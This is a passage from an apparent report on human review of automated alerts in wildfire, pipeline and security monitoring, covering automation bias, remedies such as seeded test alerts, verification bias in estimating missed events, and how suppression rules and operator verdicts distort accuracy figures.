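The best checking schedule also depends on whose interests count. The operator does the work of checking, but the company and the people living nearby suffer most of the loss from a missed leak. An operator judged on how fast they clear alerts can therefore have good reason to skip checks, even when skipping them is bad for everyone else. I find Moray and Inagaki's argument persuasive about blame, but it gives an organisation no reason to accept skipped checks, because the organisation sets the workload and the rewards.

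### What trained people do with wrong advice

An experiment can reveal automation bias only if the system's advice is sometimes wrong. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a review of automation bias for nuclear safety specialists, describes several such experiments. In one research programme, pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in the simulator. In another experiment, hospital residents read heart recordings with 57% accuracy on their own and 48% accuracy when given deliberately wrong computer interpretations.

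*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI made incorrect suggestions. Accuracy fell less among more experienced radiologists, but it still fell. The paper also cites an experiment in which recruiters given higher-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect version.

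These experiments gave people wrong advice far more often than a good system would, so their error rates do not carry over to a control room. But they do show that professionals will abandon a judgement they could have made correctly alone. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile crews fired on a British and an American aircraft that the software had misclassified, killing three people. A later analysis attributed this to unwarranted trust in the classification, which the crews' training had encouraged by putting too little weight on independent checks.

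Stein notes that there is little direct evidence from nuclear safety, and he draws mainly on medicine, aviation and defence. The work he discusses is also slower than alert review, because experts use AI to help assess safety documents over months or years. He expects the lack of time pressure to help, but he also expects reviewers to get used to a reliable tool and to assume that a colleague has checked it. Both expectations are plausible, but no field study supports either yet.

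### Simulated control rooms

The experiments closest to an industrial control room used a simulated formaldehyde plant. For *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed data from 87. Each participant dealt with three faults of increasing difficulty. The first group had unsorted alarms and paper procedures, the second had alarms sorted by priority, and the third had sorted alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the third group's setup plus an AI system that detected the fault early, explained its likely consequences and listed a shortened set of steps.

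In the two easier scenarios, the AI group reacted and recovered faster than the group with the same alarms and on-screen procedures but no AI. In the hardest scenario, which included an alarm flood, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but showed no other significant improvement. Sorting the alarms seems to have helped more in the flood, since fewer people in the second group than in the first let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm (p = 0.034). That result is fragile because the researchers made nearly 100 comparisons, and a few would look significant by chance.

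Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 people with and without AI support on the same simulator. Those with support worked faster and reported a lower workload. They also scored lower on situational awareness (their grasp of what the plant was doing and would do next), although the paper's abstract reports an increase. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the AI's suggestion than at the written procedure. The plant ended up in nearly the same state in both groups.

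One would expect lower awareness in people who have begun to rely on the software. The experiment could not show whether the lower awareness mattered, because the researchers treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and nobody had to catch a wrong one.

According to observers of the experiment in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to follow the procedures in full. Some who used the AI skipped crucial steps and failed to fix the fault. Others saw a conflict between the AI and the procedure and stopped using the AI. If working operators behave similarly, they will rely on the AI most when time is short, which is also when they are least able to check it.

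### Do people and software together beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, measured in standard deviations) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

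People and AI together did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments, where the software was 73% accurate at each task. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the software. They recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the software, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the software.

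Later evidence has not settled how general the loss is. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who did the 2024 analysis, have since built an automatically updated analysis of experiments with generative AI. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

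In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is encouraging for alert review, where software searches for problems and people judge what it finds, but it is a correlation across very different experiments. The analysis also relied on AI agents to select the papers and extract the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

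Neither analysis shows that complacency caused the losses, since people can also make results worse by overruling correct advice, and neither implies that operators should leave the process. The value of alert review depends on whether the reviewer or the software is better at judging the flagged cases. UNEP's analysts were clearly better than methane software that was right in only 9% of its checked alerts. NASA's stricter software leaves reviewers much less to correct, since 43 of its 44 alerts with a clear verdict were real. A reviewer who wrongly rejected 5% of the real ones would discard about two real plumes to remove one false alert. As software improves, review of the same quality can go from very helpful to slightly harmful.

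### Skills that fade

Operators who seldom judge cases without AI may get worse at doing so. The clearest measurement comes from medicine. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

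Evidence from infrastructure is much thinner. *Human-AI collaboration in Safety-critical Operational Decision-making* (2026), a master's thesis on energy control rooms, identifies skill loss as a risk, based on three interviews. Stein mentions the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, when the autopilot disconnected and the crew did not make the required manual recovery. He warns against attributing the accident to automation bias alone.

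Skill loss makes the other problems harder to reverse. A complacent operator can start checking again after a scare, but a reviewer who has seen only flagged pictures for two years may no longer know what an ordinary hillside looks like in haze. Stein recommends regular exercises without AI, which he notes require the organisation to keep the raw data, older analysis tools and manual procedures available. He does not test how much practice is enough. One hour of unaided practice in each twelve-hour shift would use about 8% of an operator's time.

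### Remedies and where they have evidence

Several remedies are well supported in principle, but few have evidence from people doing their normal jobs.

| Remedy | Best evidence discussed here | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded test alerts | Working airport screeners, mainly as a way to measure attention | Review time and possible confusion with real events |
| Judgement before seeing the AI's | Online experiment | Slower verdicts |
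| Independent second reviewers | In live use, but without a comparison against one reviewer | Up to twice the labour |
| Graded warnings | Small laboratory experiment, with a negative result for a reliable system | More messages to interpret |
| Separate sensors | Laboratory experiments and accident investigations | Equipment and checking time |
| Workload caps and rotation | Records of working airport screeners | More staff and handovers |
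| Feedback and practice with failures | Pilot training and laboratory experiments | Finding out what really happened |

### Seeded test alerts

Airports have the longest experience with artificial test cases. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener marks the bag as suspicious or lets it through. A message then reveals that the threat was artificial, and the machine records whether the screener found it. Real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one, but the artificial ones give the screener and the employer a regular measure of how well the screener detects threats.

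*When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) used four months of these records to study working screeners. Screeners found fewer of the artificial threats in longer shifts with many bags per minute, and in busy shifts the decline appeared within the first ten minutes. A log of real threats could not have shown this decline. The records do not show how much worse the screeners would have done without the test images, so the evidence that seeding works as a measurement is stronger than the evidence that it sustains attention.

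Adding artificial fires would probably still help somewhat, because people get worse at finding events as events become rarer, as Sawyer and Hancock's email experiment showed. In the running example, adding 100 a day would raise the share of alerts that look like real events from 1.8% to 3.7%. Operators would spend about 50 extra minutes a day on them. With two reviewers on duty, the average wait for review would rise from about 1.8 to 2.2 minutes for all alerts.

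If an operator recognises 95% of real alerts, it takes about 73 test alerts to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. At ten test alerts a shift, this takes more than seven shifts, so the method can reveal a gradual decline but is too slow to catch one bad shift.

The choice of test cases largely determines what the score means. If the artificial fires are large and obvious, an operator can score 100% and still reject faint smoke. The set should also include cases known to be harmless, such as dust plumes, because otherwise an operator who confirms everything will get a perfect score. Operators must not be able to recognise the tests by quirks in the image. The system has to reveal each test after the operator's verdict but before anyone sends a crew or closes a valve. Operators must never feel free to dismiss an alert because it might be a test.

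Stein similarly proposes inserting errors into the AI's output in nuclear safety reviews and tracking how many the reviewers catch. A falling score might warn of automation bias before an accident occurs. The recommendation is not based on a trial, though the airport records show that the measurement is practical.

### A first judgement without the software

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. Stein recommends this for conclusions that affect safety, but accepts that it is impractical for every task. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that make people think before accepting advice, including one that asked for a decision before showing the AI's suggestion. In their online experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants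 liked them less, so operators may bypass the extra step if they can.

Blinding is particularly difficult in alert review because the alert itself reveals the software's answer. Hiding the rectangle and the score reduces the software's influence, but the operator still knows that it flagged something. To hide that too, the organisation would have to mix flagged and unflagged windows. With equal numbers of each, reviewers in the running example would have another 42 hours of work a day. It would take less work to ask for a short written reason before the score appears, and to use full blinding only for a sample or for decisions as expensive as shutting down a pipeline.

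### Second reviewers

A second reviewer helps only by noticing what the first one missed. Stein cites experiments in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. Each person may assume the other has checked. UNEP and NASA both use several reviewers, but their published figures include no comparison with a single reviewer.

The time needed for a second check depends on which verdicts are reviewed. In the running example, operators confirm about 286 alerts a day, and checking those again takes less than two and a half hours. That is little time for the large gain in precision that an independent second confirmation brings. Checking the roughly 4,800 rejected alerts takes 40 hours of work a day and can recover at most four or five events. This difference helps explain why organisations prefer to double-check confirmations, even though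 wrongly rejected alerts then go undiscovered.

These gains shrink quickly if the second reviewer can see the first reviewer's verdict, so the review software should hide it until both have answered. Giving the second reviewer different evidence, or at least the original data, also helps, as the third shift's review at Marshall showed.

### Graded warnings

Software can grade its alerts by certainty, for example by reporting "warning" instead of "danger" when a detection is less certain. In theory, this shows operators where to spend their effort. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested the idea with graduate students who searched images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items. Of the bags, 30% contained such items. One version of the software reported only "danger" or "safe", while the graded version also used "warning" and "possible safe"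 for less certain cases. Each student knew whether their system was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable.

The graded messages of the 90% system contained useful information. Of every 100 bags, the system marked 16 as uncertain, and 98% of those it marked "safe" were safe. Yet students who received these messages averaged a *d′* of 1.87, compared with 2.56 for the software alone. If misses and false alarms had been equally common, the students would have missed about 17% of forbidden items and the software 10%. Students who received the simple messages beat the software by about 11%.

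This is nearly the opposite of automation bias, since the students would have done better by following the advice. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused confusion and added little when the system was almost always right. He recommends graded warnings for less reliable systems, but the two formats did not differ significantly at 70% and 80% reliability.

The study is also very small, with six students at each level of reliability. Zhou recruited 21 people and analysed 18, and the paper explains only one of the three exclusions. That person was removed for being less accurate than the software, a questionable reason in a study of whether people do worse than the software. The finding is enough to reject the assumption that more detail always helps, but it doesn't rule out graded warnings.

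Explanations have a similarly mixed record. They can make a good suggestion more useful without helping people recognise a bad one. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, but the 2026 update found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations. In a medical experiment that Stein describes, systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, and the difference between the two was not significant.

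Confidence levels may be safer for ordering the queue of alerts than for influencing the operator's verdict on each one. An operator who first opens the alerts most likely to be fires benefits from the software's estimate without having to interpret four kinds of message.

### Separate sensors

Operators benefit from seeing evidence that the alarm did not use, in a way that closer attention to the same evidence cannot match. In Elvers and Elrif's laboratory study, participants detected less as their information overlapped more with the alarm's. In Manzey's chemical-plant experiments, nearly all the students kept checking once they could see the true state of a container. Both results suggest that a second camera angle helps more than a longer look at the same picture. For a pipeline, the equivalent is pressure readings that the leak model has not already used.

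But people can have the evidence and ignore it. The pilots who followed wrong automated advice had contradictory information in the cockpit, and the control-room staff at Marshall had the flow figures. A company could require the operator to enter the second sensor's reading before rejecting a severe alarm. This would take time each time, and operators might learn to type the number without thinking. No experiment described here has tested such a rule with working operators.

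### Workload caps and rotation

Complacency grows when operators have competing tasks, so the most direct remedy is to give them fewer tasks. The airport records support this for working screeners, whose detection declined most when long shifts coincided with heavy traffic. However, the records come from normal operations, where busy periods may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

A centre that caps the number of alerts per reviewer also has to plan for the alerts above the cap. If it only limits each reviewer to 100 alerts an hour, the remaining alerts wait or are dropped, and the reviewers' accuracy improves while the system misses more events. Adding reviewers avoids this. In the running example, a third reviewer on duty would reduce the share of time each spends on alerts from 88% to 59% and the average wait from nearly two minutes to about eight seconds. Staffing one more position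 day and night takes four or five employees.

Rotating operators breaks up long periods of watching without reducing the total work. Meuter and Lacherez recommended shorter turns at the screen but recognised that these are hard to arrange when an airport is busy. In control rooms, each handover can also lose information or pass on a mistaken belief. If the incoming operator reads the raw data before hearing the previous shift's explanation, the handover can serve as an extra check.

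### Feedback and accountability

Most operators get lopsided feedback. When they confirm a fire alert, the crew soon tells them whether the fire was real, but when they reject one, they usually hear nothing unless a fire grows. A habit of rejecting alerts too quickly can therefore seem successful for months. Seeded alerts correct this because operators learn the right answer whether they confirm or reject. For ordinary alerts, someone has to investigate the outcome and report it to the operator who made the decision.

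Operators can also practise with software that fails. According to Stein, aviation training reduces automation bias more when pilots experience deliberate failures than when instructors only warn them that failures are possible. Some bias remains, which is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent it. A leak-detection team could rehearse a rupture in which the software gives a plausible but wrong explanation.

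Accountability also helps, if people feel it personally. Stein cites experiments in which participants who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely following a procedure did not protect them in the same way. He recommends making one named person responsible for each judgement. But if managers blame operators only for missed events, operators may confirm almost everything, as some outside security analysts already feel pressure to do. Managers who want careful checking also have to count unnecessary confirmations and give operators enough time to avoid both errors.

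## How can true error rates be found when the operators' verdicts are the record?

To count missed events and unnecessary confirmations, managers need to know which verdicts were wrong, but most organisations have nothing to compare the verdicts with. An alert enters the log as real because an operator confirmed it, and managers then use the log to calculate the software's precision, judge the operators and often train the next version.

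### Careless confirmation improves the score

In the running example, 1.8% of the software's alerts are real. Operators who confirm 95% of the true alerts and 4% of the false ones log 5.6% of all alerts as real. If they grow careless and confirm 20% of the false ones, they log 21%. The software hasn't changed, but its recorded precision has nearly quadrupled and is now twelve times the true figure. If operators confirmed every alert, the recorded precision would be 100%.

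Careless confirmation can also hide an improvement. Suppose a new version of the software raises half as many false alerts. Its true precision nearly doubles, from 1.8% to 3.5%, but the precision calculated from the careless team's log rises only from 21% to 23%. Most of the alerts marked "real" in that log are false alerts that operators confirmed by mistake, and their number falls along with the total number of false alerts.

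An organisation that knows *s* and *f*, for instance from seeded test alerts, can work backwards from the log. If *m* is the share of alerts that operators confirmed,

true precision = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With *m* = 21.3%, *s* = 95% and *f* = 20%, the correction gives the right precision, 1.8%. But when few alerts are real, the result depends heavily on *f*. If the estimate of *f* is one percentage point too low, the result is 3.1%, and if it is one point too high, the result is 0.4%. Measuring *f* to within one point would take about 6,100 test alerts with no event behind them. The correction works far better for software that is often right. If half of the alerts were real, the same one-point error would change the result by less than one percentage point.

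### What counts as false

Even a reviewer who made no mistakes would need a definition of "false". One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale sets off a database-attack alarm. The software is plainly wrong in that case, but another analyst described customers who call an accurate alarm a false positive because they already know about the problem.

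The verdict can also depend on what staff have told each other. A third analyst's team spent time on a flood of unusual network traffic that the networking staff at the next desks could not explain. The traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had mentioned.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, measured how much the definition matters. They worked with the nine-person security team of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois and sorted 14,429,534 network alerts from December 2020 to July 2022 by cause. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of the alerts, failed attempts for 27% and benign triggers (correct matches on legitimate activity) for 49%. They could not explain the remaining 24%. Precision therefore depends on which of these groups count as real:

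| What counts as a real alert | Alerts that qualify | Precision | Precision if every unexplained alert also qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% | 24% |
| Part of any attack, including failed ones | 3,949,759 | 27% | 51% |
| Any correct match with what the rule looks for | 11,006,771 | 76% | 100% |

None of the four groups consists of proven mistakes by the software. Anywhere from zero to 24% of the alerts could have matched something the rule was not looking for, so these data support a "false positive" figure of almost 100% or almost zero.

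The 0.01% also depends on how the software groups events into alerts. The 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks, and one attacker caused 1,101 of them, mostly by trying to log in to other computers 1,069 times. If the software had grouped those attempts into one alert, the total would have been 46. The software does group some other events, such as network scans. When the researchers split its scan summaries into one alert per target, the 14 million alerts became 49 million. A count of incidents would be less sensitive to these choices than a count of alerts.

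The label "failed attempt" is also circular, because it relies on an automatic system that blocks suspicious addresses. The researchers removed the benign triggers they could recognise, which made up about two in five of the blocked alerts. The most persistent "attacker" among the rest, active on 573 days, turned out to be a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system and had not documented.

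An organisation should choose the definition of a false positive that fits the decision it has to make. To compare two vendors' smoke detectors, a utility should count smoke from a farmer's permitted burn as a correct detection. To decide how many reviewers it needs, it should count only the alerts that required a response, which excludes the burn. Security teams face the same choice with failed attacks, which are real but often need no action. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of intrusion-detection rules, found that rules that do not distinguish successful from unsuccessful malicious actions give analysts significantly more work.

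### Correcting for the cases nobody checked

A better definition and more careful operators can make precision trustworthy, but recall also requires a count of the events that raised no alert. If people investigate only alerts, they find no missed events, and recall calculated from the log is 100%. This is the extreme case of verification bias, which arises whenever people are more likely to check flagged cases than unflagged ones.

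Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate a milder case with an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with a normal scan and find cancer in five. Among biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

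That figure is much too high, because doctors checked three-quarters of the abnormal scans but only a tenth of the normal ones. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It takes the cancer rate among the checked patients in each group and applies it to the whole group. Two-thirds of the checked patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cancers among all 100. One in eight of the checked patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 among all 400. The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

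For an alert system, let *N*₁ be the number of alerts and *p*₁ the share of checked alerts that are real. *N*₀ is the number of unflagged windows, and *p*₀ is the share of checked unflagged windows that contain an event. Then

recall = *N*₁ × *p*₁ / (*N*₁ × *p*₁ + *N*₀ × *p*₀).

The correction can make a difference to estimates from real data too. In *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of a breast cancer test, the correction lowered estimated recall from 97% to 86%.

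The formula assumes that the checked cases in each group resemble the unchecked ones. Pipeline inspectors who dig where the grass has died will find more leaks per hole than they would by digging at random, so the formula will overestimate the number of missed leaks. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that nobody can test this assumption with the data at hand, because the information that would reveal a difference is missing.

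If the inspectors record why they chose each site, statisticians can account for those reasons. Multiple imputation fills in each missing result several times with plausible values based on everything known about the case, and uses the spread of the resulting estimates to express the uncertainty. More simply, statisticians can apply the correction separately to each combination of results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this for patients who take several screening tests, and a control room could treat the software's alert and the operator's verdict as two such tests.

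Precision is easier to protect from bias because, according to de Groot and colleagues, it stays unbiased if the decision to check a case depends only on the test result. A company can therefore estimate precision fairly by investigating a random tenth of its alerts, but not by investigating the most alarming tenth.

### Ten thousand empty windows

The formula is also unreliable when the checks find few missed events. In the cancer example, doctors would calculate a recall of 77% if they found two cancers among the 40 checked patients with normal scans, 87% if they found one, and 100% if they found none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% recall after correction because its checks had found no missed cases. A single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

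The problem is far worse when events are as rare as in infrastructure. Suppose reviewers in the running example check 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged windows, which takes about 83 hours, and find no event. If a share *p* of the unflagged windows contained an event, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so the company can rule out only higher shares with 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/*n* when *n* checks find no events.

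If 0.03% of the roughly 995,000 unflagged windows contained events, the software missed about 300. It found 90, so its recall could be as low as 90/390, or 23%.

The true number of missed events is ten, and nine in ten samples of this size would include none of them. The formula would then give a recall of 100%. A sample that included one would imply about 100 missed events and a recall of 47%, and samples that included more would give lower figures. No sample of this size would therefore give the correct recall of 90%.

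If reviewers checked 10,000 windows every day for a month, they would find about three missed events, which gives an estimate of 90% with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 76% to 98%. But this would take them 2,500 hours. Catalog of Bias' *Verification bias* recommends performing the reference test on a random sample. This is sound advice for a common disease, but it takes a lot of work for wildfires because they are rare.

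### Sampling by score

The software's own scores can reduce the work. Most missed events should score only a little below the threshold, and the bell-curve model used earlier to examine lower thresholds shows how concentrated they may be:

| Unflagged windows | Number | Missed events | Windows per missed event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | about 8,500 | 5 | 1,700 |
| Next band | about 49,000 | 4 | 12,000 |
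| All lower scores | about 937,000 | 1 | 937,000 |

If reviewers spend most of their 10,000 checks on the top band, they find about five missed events a day instead of one every ten days. To estimate the total number of missed events, the company has to weight each one found according to the share of windows checked in its band. An event counts as two if reviewers checked half the windows in its band, and as 50 if they checked one in 50.

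Scores are useful for finding events that fell just below the alert threshold, but less so for events the model can't recognize, which may be in the lowest band. If a camera lens is dirty, every fire may get a low score, and a model that wasn't trained on a certain type of leak may classify it as normal flow. Some random checks among the lowest scores are still necessary, but they will seldom find anything and can't rule out that many events were missed.

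Ranking the data can replace an alert threshold. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a research group that monitors up to five million health data points a day for outbreaks and reporting errors. When the group tried threshold alerts, reviewers could not tell whether an uninteresting set of alerts meant a calm day or a badly set threshold. The new system ranks the data by how unusual they are, so reviewers can start at the top and stop when the results no longer seem worth their time. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with one or two when they had searched by hand. The evaluation did not count the events they missed further down the list.

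### Evidence from outside the alert system

A company can avoid searching through empty windows if it learns of events from another source. Suppose a satellite detected 40 fires in the area the cameras cover, and the cameras detected 30 of those. The cameras' estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 86%. This estimate is much tighter than one from 10,000 random windows.

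The satellite can miss some fires, as long as it is equally likely to detect the fires the cameras missed and the ones they found. Usually it isn't, because large fires are easier for both to detect, and the estimate is then too high. A very sensitive second network, such as the dense seismic one Moore and Russell used, reduces this problem.

Field inspection gives stronger evidence about a single case, as long as the company inspects flagged and unflagged places in the same way. Often it digs up the pipe after an alert but assumes that a place without an alert has no leak unless somebody reports one. De Groot and colleagues describe a medical study with the same flaw. Patients whom a simple arm movement flagged for a possible elbow fracture had an X-ray, while most of the others got a phone call a week or so later. Because 181 of the unflagged patients also had an X-ray, the researchers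 could estimate the result of X-raying everyone. In that estimate, the chance that an unflagged patient had no fracture fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. An excavation finds small seeps that nobody would ever report, so a pipeline company that mixes the two methods will count seeps as leaks only where the software raised an alert, which makes recall look too high. De Groot and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each method of checking.

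Incident records take less work to collect, since organisations keep them anyway. Yang and colleagues compared alerts with the reports that the supercomputing center's security team wrote after successful attacks. The network monitoring tool helped discover seven of 11 attacks between 2018 and 2022. Users reported two of the other four, and other tools or outside parties revealed the rest. That is a recall of 64%, although with so few attacks the true figure could easily be between 35% and 85%. The 64% is also probably too high, since the records leave out attacks that nobody discovered.

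The records also show when an alert came. In the attack behind the 1,101 alerts, the intruder entered at 3:42 a.m. through an account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the compromised computer began scanning other machines, and an analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. If recall requires a warning before the break-in, this attack counts as a miss.

When a company stages an event, it knows the right answer in advance. A pipeline company can simulate a leak by drawing fluid off through a valve at a measured rate, then check whether the software raises an alert and the operators recognise it. In security, *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks to measure how well a security operations centre performs. A staged leak tests both the software and the operator, whereas a seeded test alert tests only the operator because it enters the queue after the software's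 detection step.

If a company stages 30 leaks and its staff catch 27, the estimated recall is 90%, with an interval from about 74% to 97%. This estimate applies only to leaks like the staged ones. A company that draws off a large flow on a calm afternoon learns little about whether its staff would catch a slow seep during a restart. It should therefore choose the leak sizes, places and operating conditions before the test. It should also keep the schedule secret from the control room. Staged leaks do not measure precision, which depends on the number of false alerts on ordinary days.

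The easiest way to check precision is to have a second reviewer judge past alerts without seeing the first verdicts. In the careless team's log, only about 8 of every 100 confirmed alerts are real, and a skilled reviewer could discover this from a random sample of 100 in under an hour. Wrongly rejected alerts take much longer to find, because only about one rejected alert in 900 was real. The second reviewer also needs better evidence than the first had, such as later images or a report from the crew. Otherwise both may mistake the same dust for smoke, and their agreement will seem to confirm a wrong verdict.

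### When rejected alerts change the software

A wrong verdict distorts the figures, and it can also change what the software detects later, because organisations use rejected alerts to write suppression rules. If dust from a quarry sets off a camera every morning, someone may tell the software to ignore that part of the picture. False alerts then fall and precision rises, but a fire behind the quarry will raise no alert, and it won't count as a miss in a log that contains only alerts.

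In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and U (2026) tracked such exceptions through nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that security software uses to search computer logs for signs of attack. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which lists circumstances in which the rule should not raise an alert. One rule, for example, looks for programs that read the part of Windows memory where passwords are stored. In 2021 a maintainer added another program to this rule's exclusions by changing a single line of the file.

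Among 8,234 changes to the rules' logic, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. When maintainers did remove an exclusion, they did so within a year about three-quarters of the time.

Dhananjeyan and U suggest a reason exclusions stay in place that applies equally to cameras and pipelines. People usually review a rule because it has raised an alert. An exclusion prevents the alert, so nothing prompts them to check whether the exclusion still makes sense. Whoever is dealing with unwanted alerts also has an immediate need to add an exclusion, but nobody is responsible for removing it later, which requires knowing why it was added.

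Maintainers did not seem to take more care where the risk was greater. Some rules were the only ones in the collection for a particular attack technique, and exclusions on those rules lasted as long as exclusions on rules with backups (*p* = 0.49). But there were only 71 of them, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

The collection's maintainers respond to reports from many places, so it is not a record of one organisation's decisions. Users who download the rules inherit exclusions for software they may not run. The researchers identified exclusions with an automatic test, and the one person who checked a sample by hand agreed with 83% of its positive results. The test also misses some kinds of narrowing, so the true ratio would be higher. More importantly, the study does not count attacks that went undetected because of an exclusion, and many old exclusions may still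 be justified.

An intruder without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the exclusions based on a file's location or name by choosing the right file name. An exclusion can also hide a leak that happens to occur under the conditions it covers. If Enbridge had turned its analysts' usual explanation into a rule that suppressed leak alarms during column separation, nobody would have seen the alarms at Marshall.

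Verdicts can do similar damage when they are used as training labels. In the careless team's log, about 1,000 of the 1,085 confirmed "fires" a day are false, so software trained on them would learn mainly what the operators mistake for smoke. The rejected alerts contain only four or five real fires, but these are likely to be faint, and the software would learn to ignore others like them. Joshi and colleagues warn of a related effect in health monitoring, where alerts tuned to reviewers' expectations often catch only the kinds of anomaly reviewers already know about.

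Security data are also hard to label, because failed attacks and benign triggers fit neither of the usual labels, malicious and harmless. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained to treat them as malicious may produce even more irrelevant alerts. Labelling them harmless is no better, because they show the same patterns as real attacks. The researchers recommend separate labels for successful attacks, failed attempts and benign triggers.

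An organisation can limit the damage by giving each exclusion an expiry date and a written reason, so that someone has to reconsider it even if no alert appears. It can also keep logging what the excluded rule would have flagged and review a random sample. This is a far better place to search for missed events than unflagged windows in general, because the software used to flag cases like these. It can train the software only on alerts whose outcome a crew or another sensor has established, although that leaves fewer examples and over-represents events large enough to attract attention.

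Feedback from outside the alert system can restore or add coverage. At the supercomputing center, an intruder used a stolen account to mine cryptocurrency without raising an alert, and the security team learned of it from another source. The team then wrote rules for that behaviour, and the software raised an alert when someone later mined cryptocurrency from an internal account.

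## What should a published accuracy figure state, and what do the rules require?

The company in the running example could truthfully advertise 99.98% accuracy for its cameras and operators together, even though seven in ten of the alerts its operators confirm are false and about one event in seven never reaches responders. A buyer or regulator can't see this from a single percentage and needs a short form instead.

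The form below covers 30 days of the example. It assumes that responders report what they find after every confirmed alert and that the company checks random samples of everything else.

### What the company measured

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period and sites | 30 days, about 700 camera stations |
| Software | One version and one alert threshold throughout |
| Unit counted | One panorama from one station, taken every minute (a window) |
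| Event | Smoke from any vegetation fire, including permitted burns |
| Windows monitored | 30,000,000 |
| Base rate | 0.01%, or about 3,000 windows with an event |
| Reference standard | Responders' reports on all 8,565 confirmed alerts; later images for 10,700 random rejected alerts, of which 10 were real |
| Search for missed events | 300,000 random windows without an alert, of which 3 contained an event |

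The same false alerts can look rare or frequent depending on the unit and the denominator. HPWREN (2021), a research network with cameras in Southern California, reported that its smoke detector produced 20 false positives a day across 100 cameras, or one per camera every five days. A fire agency can use that figure to plan staffing. If each camera took one picture a minute, the same 20 alerts would be 0.014% of all pictures, which sounds better but is less useful. A reader cannot calculate precision from either figure because neither includes the number of real alerts.

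A buyer can use the base rate to adapt the results to its own network. If fires appear on its cameras half as often, it should expect precision after review of about 18% instead of 30% with the same software and reviewers. The form also has to define an event so that the buyer can make this adjustment.

Results from a clear June may not hold in a foggy November, and a new model or threshold can make all earlier results obsolete. A company that updates its software halfway through the measurement period should report results from before and after the update separately.

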